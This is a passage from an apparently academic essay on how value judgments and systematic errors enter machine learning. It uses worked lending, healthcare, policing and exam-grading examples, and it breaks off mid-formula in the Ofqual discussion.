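Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and the assumptions about a particular subject that somebody has to add to it. He starts with Bayesian learning, in which a person gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it when evidence arrives. The rule for revising the probability of hypothesis H after evidence E is

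P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. The rule is the same in every subject, but the prior differs. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. If her prior reflects a strong belief that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, she can infer that other samples very probably have the same form.

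Her motivating reason for this prior is epistemic, because she thinks the principle is true. The learning rule also has epistemic justifying reasons. Philosophers have argued, for instance, that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are less accurate overall than they could have been. Critics reply that such arguments depend on choosing a measure of accuracy, and that this choice is partly pragmatic.

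The chemist may still be unable to ultimately justify her principle in a way that would satisfy Hume. Sterkenburg denies that social values must then supply the justification. If Hume is right that nothing can ultimately justify an inference from past to future, social values can't either. A commitment to equality, for example, gives the chemist no reason to expect the next sample to have the same form. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying somewhere, and that choosing where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg finds this a natural thought, but notes that it assumes a view of justification on which someone must actively decide where to stop.

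### No free lunch

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to strengthen the case that learning from data requires value judgments by using the mathematical "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into ten types, and its records show whether each of seven types repays. Each of the other three may repay or default, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Whatever a program predicts for one of these three types, it is right in four of the possibilities and wrong in the other four. Its error rate on the unknown types, averaged over all eight possibilities, is therefore one half, and the lender could do as well by tossing a coin. A cleverer program would not help, because the average includes the possibilities in which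 past borrowers are no guide to new ones.

Dotan concludes that accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another unless people make assumptions about the problem. She thinks other epistemic values don't help, because the theorem also makes them hard to justify in purely epistemic terms. If simplicity is good only because it leads to accurate predictions, justifying it requires the same assumptions. She therefore thinks it natural to turn to non-epistemic values. Unlike Longino's examples, which depend on particular episodes in the history of science, the theorem applies to any subject and any reasoner, however capable.

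The argument's weak point is that it gives all eight possibilities equal weight when averaging. This amounts to assuming that the seven known types have no bearing on the other three, which few lenders believe. Sterkenburg considers this assumption question-begging because it rules out learning from the start, but he grants that Dotan doesn't need it. A weaker result is that for every learning method there is some situation in which it will very probably do badly, and this is enough to show that every method needs assumptions.

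It does not show that the assumptions must be social. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the theorems treat algorithms as purely data-driven. In practice, a builder gives a general rule a set of candidate models, called a model class, that she thinks suits the problem. The most basic rule in machine learning is to choose the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Theorists have proved a guarantee for it. If the examples come independently from one unchanging source, the model class H is limited enough and there are enough examples, then with high probability

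true error of the chosen model ≤ lowest true error in H + ε

where the true error is the chance of getting a new case wrong and ε is a small margin. The guarantee compares the chosen model only with others in the class. If every candidate is poor, the rule will find one of the least poor.

This gives builders an epistemic reason to prefer simple model classes, since the guarantee fails for classes that are too rich. It also weakens Johnson's claim that simplicity is partly political. But the theory fits today's systems less well, because modern neural networks predict new cases well despite being far more complex than they should be under the theory. Sterkenburg notes that theorists don't yet understand why.

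### The digit reader

Sterkenburg tests his account on a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They took the digits from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and turned each into an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The program was an early convolutional neural network, which detects the same small features, such as the end of a stroke, anywhere in an image.

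The designers had epistemic reasons for this structure, which did not depend on a view about how society should be. They knew that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, and that a digit remains the same digit when it shifts slightly. Building this knowledge into the network reduced the number of weights it had to learn, which they expected to improve its performance on new images.

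The training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly as the weights change, so the network's designers couldn't count misread digits and instead used the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. They also had to choose starting values for the weights. These choices had to make the computation manageable, and considerations of truth did not single out one best option. Sterkenburg concludes that reasons unrelated to truth always enter when people turn a theory of learning into a working program.

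Whether this proves Johnson right depends on what counts as a value. Choosing a formula because a computer can handle it is a practical judgment, but most people wouldn't call it a political one. Sterkenburg leaves the question open, citing Brown, who thinks practical considerations are no less of a problem for the value-free ideal than other non-epistemic values. That may be true of an ideal that admits only epistemic reasons, but an applicant worried about unfair treatment has more reason to care about social values than computational convenience.

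Social values enter more clearly through the choices made around the learning algorithm. Somebody decided that a machine should take over reading postcodes from people, and that handwriting from Buffalo was representative enough. Sterkenburg at first sets such choices aside by treating the measure of error as part of the problem and the learning algorithm as part of the solution. He then admits that the two cannot be fully separated in practice, because the designers chose their measure of error partly to suit the training method. If choices at different stages affect one another, social aims can influence the learning algorithm too.

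Underdetermination therefore shows that learning needs assumptions, but not that every assumption rests on a social value. The argument from inductive risk links learning to social values more directly, whenever people will act on a program's output. Sterkenburg does not try to refute this argument and reports that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind.

### Which influences are legitimate

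If values influence every system in use, calling a particular system value-laden is no longer a criticism. The critic has to say which influences are legitimate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the existing answers by how they separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones.

Axiological proposals are based on the merits of the values themselves. Proponents may endorse fairness or transparency, for example, and reject racism, but people in a pluralistic society disagree about which values are good and which matter most. Consequentialist proposals are based on results. The most common version among engineers allows any influence that does not harm the system's measured performance, but a program can score well on a test and still hurt people in ways the test doesn't measure.

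Functionalist proposals assess values by the role they play. Heather Douglas allows values to help determine how much evidence a claim needs, but not to count directly as reasons for accepting it. Elizabeth Anderson holds that values must not drive an inquiry towards a predetermined conclusion. Because a wrongful refusal does serious harm, a lender who followed these rules could demand stronger evidence before classing someone as a likely defaulter. But it could not record defaulters as repayers out of a wish that two groups repaid equally often. The rules fit predictions better than decisions, because whether an applicant will repay is a question of fact, while values are directly relevant to whether to lend to her.

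In other proposals, legitimacy depends on more than the individual builder. On coordinative accounts, a choice is legitimate if it meets the standards others expect the builder to follow. On systemic accounts, including Longino's, legitimacy depends on whether the whole social arrangement in which the work takes place meets certain conditions.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes testing all of these answers for contextual adequacy. A good answer should lead to systems that suit their purpose, their users, the methods involved and the circumstances of use. An accurate medical program may still be unsuitable for a hospital in another region if doctors there trust it too much or too little. Under this test, good performance alone does not justify a system. Intentions are not a sufficient guide either because, as Ratti and Russo emphasise in *Science and Values*, a method can promote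 values that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

Judging a model by its contextual adequacy, however, requires first accepting its purpose. A model that finds the borrowers most likely to pay late fees may suit a lender's purpose well. The paper allows for rejecting a purpose outright, but its test offers no way to decide when to do so. Johnson proposes involving outsiders in these judgments through ethical review boards like those that oversee scientific research. The boards would check the builders' choices, but their members would still have to agree on which purposes are acceptable.

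## How the choice of target and data produces systematic error

Before training a program, its builders decide what it will predict and which records it will learn from. Either choice can produce a systematic error that training can't remove. The error may come from the builders' values or from a factual mistake. One way to tell is to ask whether they would change the choice after learning of the error. If they would, a factual mistake is enough to explain it; if not, they have decided that something else, such as cost or convenience, matters more than correcting it.

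### When a flawed label becomes a bias

Almost every label is wrong about some people. If mistakes are equally common in each direction, the program gets worse at telling individuals apart, but its estimate for the group is still right on average. The group estimate becomes biased when more of the mistakes go in one direction.

Let r be the share of a group who truly repay, m the share of repayers whom the records list as defaulters, and f the share of defaulters whom the records list as repayers. Then

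recorded rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

bias = recorded rate − r = (1 − r)f − rm

In the lending example, the records list 100 of group B's 600 repayers as defaulters, so m is 1/6. They make no mistakes about defaulters, so f is 0:

bias = 0.40 × 0 − 0.60 × 1/6 = −0.10

If the records also listed 100 of group B's 400 defaulters as repayers, f would be 0.25 and the bias would be zero. The lender would have the correct default rate for the group, even though 200 people's outcomes would be recorded incorrectly.

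More records of the same kind would reduce only the chance error, from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 records to about 0.16 with 100,000. The systematic error would remain, and the lender would be more confident in an incorrect estimate.

The error then passes into the scores. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, under certain causal assumptions, group membership influences the best possible score in the same ways it influences the outcome being predicted. A gap between groups in the records therefore reappears in the scores.

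The figure of −0.10 doesn't show why the lender relied on these records. A lender that has never heard of informal lending makes a factual mistake. Another lender may know about it but choose not to pay for better records, since the applicants it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. That choice is a value commitment, though it leads to the same estimate of 0.50.

### Cost as a label for illness

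The best-known case of a flawed label comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the product's inputs, label and scores, and records of what later happened to the patients.

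The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

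At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Counting conditions ignores how severe they are, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results showed that Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

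The error came from the label the software predicted, which was a patient's total medical costs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations for the gap, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate their illness.

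To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data, changing only the label. They tested the models on the remaining third and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
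| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That rise measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of any new label the study tested.

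Doctors corrected little of the error. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

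In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the subject of the study, to show that the software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was highly predictive of cost. This was true, but the complaint was about which patients got care.

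The choice of cost as the label could reflect a value commitment or a factual mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because the programmes aim partly to save money and insurers already record costs well. A builder who cared only about illness could also have chosen cost, mistakenly believing that it tracked illness equally well in both groups. The manufacturer's willingness to try another label suggests that a mistake explains at least part of the error. However, if a health system only wants to find expensive patients, cost is what it means to measure, and the scores predicted cost with almost no bias. Building the new index also required deciding how to weigh health against cost, which data cannot settle.

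Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, so even a perfect measure of illness could select the wrong patients. A comatose patient, for example, may have very high predicted costs but little use for a care coordinator. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics switched from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce their emergency visits and hospital stays. Compared with clinics that kept the old ranking, these visits fell by 92 per 1,000 patient-months. Managers chose which clinics switched, and some of the researchers worked for the organisation that provided the care, so a randomised trial would be more convincing.

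### Arrest as a label for crime

The health researchers could replace cost with a more direct measure of illness, but builders of crime prediction tools have no such alternative. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that courts and prisons still commonly use predictions of rearrest. Evaluators often call these tools objective because two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same score.

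That test assumes that equal arrest records mean equal offending. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, start from a simple formula:

offences = arrests / arrest rate

where the arrest rate is the share of offences that lead to an arrest. Someone with three arrests has probably committed about 30 offences if police make an arrest for one offence in ten, but only about 10 if they make an arrest for three in ten.

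Zilka and colleagues calculated scores from four risk tools for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, depending on the tool, than White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. The researchers then used national surveys of drug use and of crime victims to estimate how many offences had not led to arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records. Among people whose expanded records were similar, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. The exact figures depend on applying national arrest rates to one county and on assumptions about who committed the unrecorded offences. Still, comparing people by arrests alone can hide most of the gap.

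Giving a program more information can make this problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, she has probably committed fewer offences than the other person, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. She is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A program that learns to predict arrests will use her address to raise her score, when it should lower it.

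Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is associated with a higher label but a lower value of the construct, or the reverse. Applying this rule to crime requires an assumption about how neighbourhood relates to offending, because nobody observes offending directly. Healthcare offers a better test because researchers can measure illness. They trained two models to predict cost, using data that Obermeyer's team had released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. At every programme size, the model without past spending and demographic details found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients.

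Whether arrest data overstate offending by Black people depends on the type of crime. Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite pattern in some 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of cases with a White offender and 42 per cent of cases with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape.

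Most of the gap came from differences between places. Police in Memphis, Tennessee, made arrests for 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made arrests for 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. The data cover only crimes that police knew about, and reporting practices may differ between areas. Even so, the study makes it hard to accept Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's general claim that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting risk. The direction of the error seems to depend on the crime and the place. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated policing in Baltimore, similarly found that the pattern of bias changed with the prediction method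 and the crime records used.

Builders may use arrest data only because they have nothing better, and the values that shape the data may be those of the police rather than their own. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police departments may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, which would be a judgment about whose injuries matter. They also suggest that people in communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less, so arrest rates could differ even if detectives tried equally hard everywhere. In either case, a builder who treats an arrest record as a plain account of someone's behaviour makes a factual mistake.

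### Unrepresentative and representative samples

An estimate can be systematically wrong even when every label is right. Suppose the lender corrects its records but draws all its group B records from one branch, in a town where a factory has closed and only half of those borrowers repaid. It again estimates group B's repayment rate at 0.50, when the true rate is 0.60, and adding more borrowers from the same branch would not correct the error.

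Having few records from a group causes a different problem, larger random error, which more data does reduce. If the lender draws 900 borrowers at random from group A and 100 from group B, both estimates are right on average, but the estimate for A is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points and the one for B by about 4.9.

If group B makes up a tenth of all borrowers, the lender's sample is representative, but the program may still serve group B badly. Suppose the lender wants one rule for everybody. In group A, a gap in employment usually signals trouble repaying, but many reliable borrowers in group B have gaps because they do seasonal work.

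| Rule | Correct in group A (900 people) | Correct in group B (100 people) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse applicants with a gap | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Refuse applicants without a gap | 180 | 60 | 240 |

A program that minimises total errors will refuse people with gaps in employment, although that is wrong for 60 per cent of group B. Sampling 500 people from each group would not change this, because refusing them would still be right in 600 cases and wrong in 400. Using a separate rule for each group would raise the number of correct decisions to 780, but the program would need data on which group an applicant belonged to, or why she had been out of work.

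The lender may have assumed that a gap means the same thing in both groups, which is a factual mistake. If it knows that the meaning differs and still uses one rule for both, it has decided that simplicity, or ignoring group membership, is worth the extra errors in group B.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

The lending example has so far ignored that a real lender learns outcomes only for the people it approves. Police likewise find out whether a pedestrian is carrying drugs or weapons only if they search him, and a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether he would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

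The missing outcomes matter most when decision makers know things that are not in the records. Among applicants with identical files, a loan officer may approve those who explain their finances well in an interview. If her judgment is at all accurate, the people she approves will repay more often than the people she refuses would have. A program trained only on the files and outcomes of approved borrowers will therefore overestimate the repayment rate among all applicants with that file.

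People often assume that a program trained on prejudiced decisions must repeat the prejudice, and sum this up as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that the result depends on how the prejudice enters the data. In their model, police officers search a pedestrian if

P(contraband) ≥ c for White pedestrians

P(contraband) ≥ c − τ for Black pedestrians

where c is the cost of a search compared with the benefit of finding something, and τ is the officers' bias. The officers judge the probability from recorded facts, such as age and location, and from unrecorded ones, such as how the person behaves.

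As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose the recorded facts are identical for every member of a group of Black pedestrians. The officers can see that a third have a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30 per cent chance, and a third have a 50 per cent chance. The true average is 0.30. Let c be 0.40. The last three columns of the table show what a program would learn from each of three possible labels.

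| Officers' bias (τ) | Searched if risk is at least | Contraband found, among people searched | Searched or not, everyone | Contraband found, counting unsearched people as carrying none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Unbiased officers search only the riskiest third, so a program that learns from the results of searches puts everyone's risk at 0.50. As officers become more biased against Black pedestrians, they also search less suspicious Black pedestrians and find contraband less often, so the program's estimate for this group falls to 0.40 and then to 0.30. If White pedestrians carry contraband as often as Black pedestrians, their estimate stays at 0.50, because the officers' standard for them hasn't changed. The program then rates Black pedestrians as less risky than White ones, which Rambachan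 and Roth call bias reversal.

The usual slogan holds for the other two labels. A program that predicts whether officers would search someone imitates those officers, so its estimate for Black pedestrians rises with their bias. The estimate also rises with their bias if the builder treats everyone the police didn't search as innocent. In that case, the most biased officers produce the most accurate estimate for Black pedestrians, 0.30, but the estimate for White pedestrians stays at 0.17, so the program wrongly ranks Black pedestrians as the greater risk.

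Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions with data on New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They took stops that had led to a search and deleted some of the results to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. They also withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the program. As the simulated bias grew, the program placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it was trained on the results of searches, and more when it was trained on either of the other labels. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not that any police force's software has behaved this way.

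The reversal happens only under several conditions. Officers must see something useful that the records omit. Otherwise, among people with the same records, those who were searched would carry contraband as often as those who weren't. Search results must also be accurate, which means that officers don't plant evidence or ignore what they find. Finally, the program must use race or other features that reveal it. If it can't identify race perfectly, the effect can run in either direction.

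Rambachan and Roth allow that officers' bias in this model may arise from preferences, differences in cost or misperceptions, and not necessarily from hostility. Either a value or a factual mistake could therefore produce the same searches. The builder's choice of label then determines whether the program reverses the bias or repeats it. Treating unsearched people as innocent fills gaps in the data with a factual assumption that is usually false.

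The same reasoning applies to loans, except that a biased loan officer approves fewer people, rather than searching more. Suppose a third of each group has a 40 per cent chance of repaying, a third has a 60 per cent chance and a third has an 80 per cent chance, so the true repayment rate is 60 per cent in both groups. The loan officer approves people in group A if their chance is at least 50 per cent, but requires at least 70 per cent for group B. Approved borrowers then repay at a rate of 70 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. A program trained on these borrowers overestimates the repayment rate of both groups, especially group B.

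The original fault in the records, which list one in six of group B's repayers as defaulters, lowers the recorded repayment rate among its approved borrowers to 0.80 × 5/6, or about 0.67. That is above the true rate of 0.60 but below group A's 0.70. The loan officer's prejudice alone would have led the program to favour group B. When the faulty records are added, the program favours group A, although the two groups repay equally often.

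## How the choice of loss, model and threshold produces systematic error

A lender with accurate records and a representative sample can still make systematic errors. Yann LeCun, whose team built the digit reader, seemed to deny this in June 2020, after a program for sharpening photographs turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote on Twitter. Stinson argues that engineers' choices of algorithm and model can also produce bias. One of these choices is the loss function, the formula that assigns a number to a program's mistakes during training. Training makes that number as small as possible, so the formula determines which mistakes the program learns to avoid.

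### From costs to a threshold

A lender can express its view of different mistakes after training, when it sets the threshold. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, L the cost of a default and G the cost of refusing a good borrower. Approving the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because she defaults with probability 1 − p. Refusing her has an expected cost of pG. The lender should approve her if approval costs no more than refusal:

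(1 − p)L ≤ pG

p ≥ L / (L + G)

If one bad loan is as serious as losing four good customers, L is 4, G is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. The lender then refuses people with a 70 per cent chance of repaying, although most of them would repay. Refusing 100 such people loses 70 good customers, at a cost of 70. Approving them all leads to 30 defaults, at a cost of 120.

Setting G at 1 counts only the lender's own loss. If the lender also counts the applicant's loss, valued at 3, G rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Refusing the same 100 people now produces a loss of 280, so the lender should approve them. They are as likely to repay as before, but the decision changes because the lender now counts their losses, which is how the formula represents inductive risk.

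*Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, points out that with this method a user can adjust the threshold to new costs without retraining the program if the scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores match actual repayment rates, so 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) says that a threshold of 1/4 "biases" a program towards positive predictions, implicitly comparing it with a program that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The threshold is correct under the unequal weights from which it was derived.

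A threshold can also affect groups very differently even when their scores are unbiased. Suppose the lender has corrected its records, and 600 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would repay. Its files on group A are detailed enough for it to score half the group at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3. Its files on group B contain so little information that everyone gets 0.6. Both sets of scores are right on average, since they predict 600 repayments in each group (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.3 in group A and 1,000 × 0.6 in group B). With a threshold of 0.8, the lender approves 500 people in group A and nobody in group B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.5, it approves the same 500 and everyone in group B.

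### Putting the costs into training

The lender could build the same value judgment into the loss function instead. The usual loss for a program that outputs probabilities is log loss. If s is the score, the loss is −log(s) for a borrower who repaid and −log(1 − s) for one who defaulted, so a confident score that turns out wrong is heavily penalised. To treat defaults as four times as serious, the lender multiplies the second term by four. For applicants whose true probability of repaying is p, the expected loss is then

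−p log(s) − 4(1 − p) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the score that minimises it:

s = p / (p + 4(1 − p))

| True probability of repaying | Score after weighted training |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 |

An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying gets a score of 0.27, which has a statistical bias of about −0.33 as an estimate of her chance. However, the weighting keeps applicants in the same order, and it turns a true probability of 0.8 into a score of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 on the biased scores therefore approves the same people as a cut-off of 0.8 on the unbiased ones.

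Two lenders with the same values can thus make identical decisions while only one has biased scores. An auditor would find the bias by comparing scores with outcomes. The bias matters more if someone uses the score for another purpose. A loan officer who set interest rates from a score of 0.27 would charge the applicant for a 73 per cent risk of default, when her real risk was 40 per cent.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the general formula and test it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2 per cent of them labelled as showing pneumonia. Engineers often give pneumonia extra weight in training because it is rare and missing it is dangerous. The scores matched the actual rates of pneumonia only when both kinds of mistake had equal weight. At a weight of 99 to 1, the formula turns a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia into a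 score of 0.5. Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the distortion, but a doctor or loan officer who sees only the score cannot. In the X-ray test, the corrected scores matched the actual rates. For the lender, the correction is p = 4s / (1 + 3s).

Costs can also enter through the training data, a third option that *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) lists alongside the loss and adjustments after training. If a lender includes every default four times, the effect on the loss is the same as multiplying each default's term by four. An auditor might take the resulting file for an unrepresentative sample, when the lender had repeated the defaults deliberately to express a value judgment.

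In theory these methods lead to the same decisions, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighted training can make a program learn less well. They trained two versions of a neural network to detect pneumonia. For one, they used a weight of 99 to 1 throughout training. For the other, they applied the weights only afterwards, to its predictions. Over five runs, the version trained without weights had an average weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the version trained to minimise that loss.

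Their explanation is that, under such a lopsided loss, a high pneumonia score is the safest answer for almost any image. Learning to tell the images apart reduces the loss only slightly, so training does less to encourage it. The effect was only 1.4 per cent for another lung condition, and for two of the four conditions the final classifications were no better on average. Earlier research had generally found that it mattered little whether builders applied their judgements about the seriousness of each kind of error during training or afterwards. Still, the result gives builders a reason to keep those judgements in the threshold, where other people can also see and change them.

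Philosophers disagree about how central the loss function is. Justin Biddle (2022) lists six points at which the developers of tools for predicting reoffending make value judgments:

- identifying and framing the problem
- choosing the data and what the model should be able to do
- balancing accuracy against explainability
- choosing a conception of fairness
- choosing the form of the output
- deciding how transparent the system will be in use

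Sterkenburg notes that Biddle does not discuss the loss function, and contrasts him with Karaca (2021), who argues that social values enter the construction of classification models mainly through cost-sensitive learning, which minimises the cost of mistakes instead of their number. The lending example supports Karaca's emphasis on costs, but a builder can leave costs out of training and account for them when setting the threshold. Someone who applies a cut-off of 0.5 to unweighted scores also makes a judgment about costs, perhaps without noticing, because that cut-off is right only if L equals G.

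### Minimising the average

As the rule about gaps in employment showed, a program that makes the fewest total errors may serve a large group at the expense of a small one. Stinson observes that engineers often assume the goal is to minimize total errors, although they could choose another.

One of her examples is k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters. It places a centre in each cluster so that the points are, in total, as close as possible to their nearest centre. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, k-means with two centres may put both in the large group.

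A bank choosing sites for two branches could face the same problem. Suppose 900 customers live in a town, half in each of two districts six kilometres apart, and 50 live in a village ten kilometres from the nearer district. With a branch in each district, only the villagers have to travel, and the total distance is 50 × 10 = 500 kilometres. With one branch in the village and another midway between the districts, the total is 900 × 3 = 2,700 kilometres. Minimising the total therefore puts both branches in the town. If the bank instead minimised the average journey of the worse-off group, it would choose the village and the midpoint, because the townspeople would then travel three kilometres, whereas the villagers would travel ten under the other plan. The bank has accurate addresses for everyone in both cases, so the difference comes from what it chose to minimise.

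### Accepting bias to reduce total error

Sometimes a biased estimate is more accurate than an unbiased one. Statisticians often measure an estimate's accuracy by its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance measures how much the estimate changes from one random sample to another. It can be worth accepting some bias to reduce the variance, which statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off.

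Suppose the lender has only 25 records from a small group whose true repayment rate is 0.60. The plain average of those records is unbiased, but its variance is 0.60 × 0.40 / 25 = 0.0096, so it is typically wrong by about ten percentage points. The lender also knows that the rate among all its borrowers is 0.50, and it moves the group's estimate halfway towards that figure. The new estimate averages 0.55, which is a bias of −0.05. Because the 25 records now have half the influence, the variance falls to a quarter of its former value:

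(−0.05)² + 0.0024 = 0.0049

The mean squared error has roughly halved. But the lender would not do so well with every group of 25.

| Group's true repayment rate | Error of the plain average | Bias after moving halfway to 0.50 | Error after moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 | 0.0096 | −0.05 | 0.0049 |
| 0.80 | 0.0064 | −0.15 | 0.0241 |

The group that resembles other borrowers gains most. The group with a rate of 0.80 has almost four times the error, and the lender may refuse its members loans because it assumes they are like everyone else. A group that repays less often than average would benefit from the same assumption. With only 25 records, the lender can't be sure which kind of group this is. As Waters and Honenberger point out, a bias improves accuracy only if it has the right direction and size.

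How far the lender should move its estimate toward the wider average also depends on how much data it has. With 1,000 records from the group whose true rate is 0.60, moving the estimate halfway would raise the error from 0.00024 to 0.00256. Statisticians therefore usually give the wider average less weight as a group's own records accumulate.

### A-level grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, faced a similar trade-off in 2020. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled A-levels, the exams on which universities base most offers to school leavers. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how it produced 718,276 A-level grades without exams. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes broadly similar methods in Scotland, Wales and Northern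 Ireland.

Teachers gave each student the grade they thought she would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. Earlier research suggested that the rankings would be more reliable than the grades. Teachers tend to overestimate about a third of grades and underestimate about a sixth. Awarding the teachers' grades in 2020 would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, which Ofqual considered implausible.

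For large classes, Ofqual used the rankings but ignored the teachers' grades. It started with the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than earlier students. In its worked example, 19.1 per cent of a school's past students had received an A or A*. The prediction from national patterns was 18.8 per cent for those students and 22.5 per cent for the class of 2020, so the school's share could rise by up to 3.7 percentage points. Ofqual then assigned the school's grades to its students in order of rank.

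The past results of a small class are a poor guide to its next ones, so Ofqual relied more on teachers there. It measured class size by combining the number of students in 2020, n₁, with the number in the past results, n₂:

H = 2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

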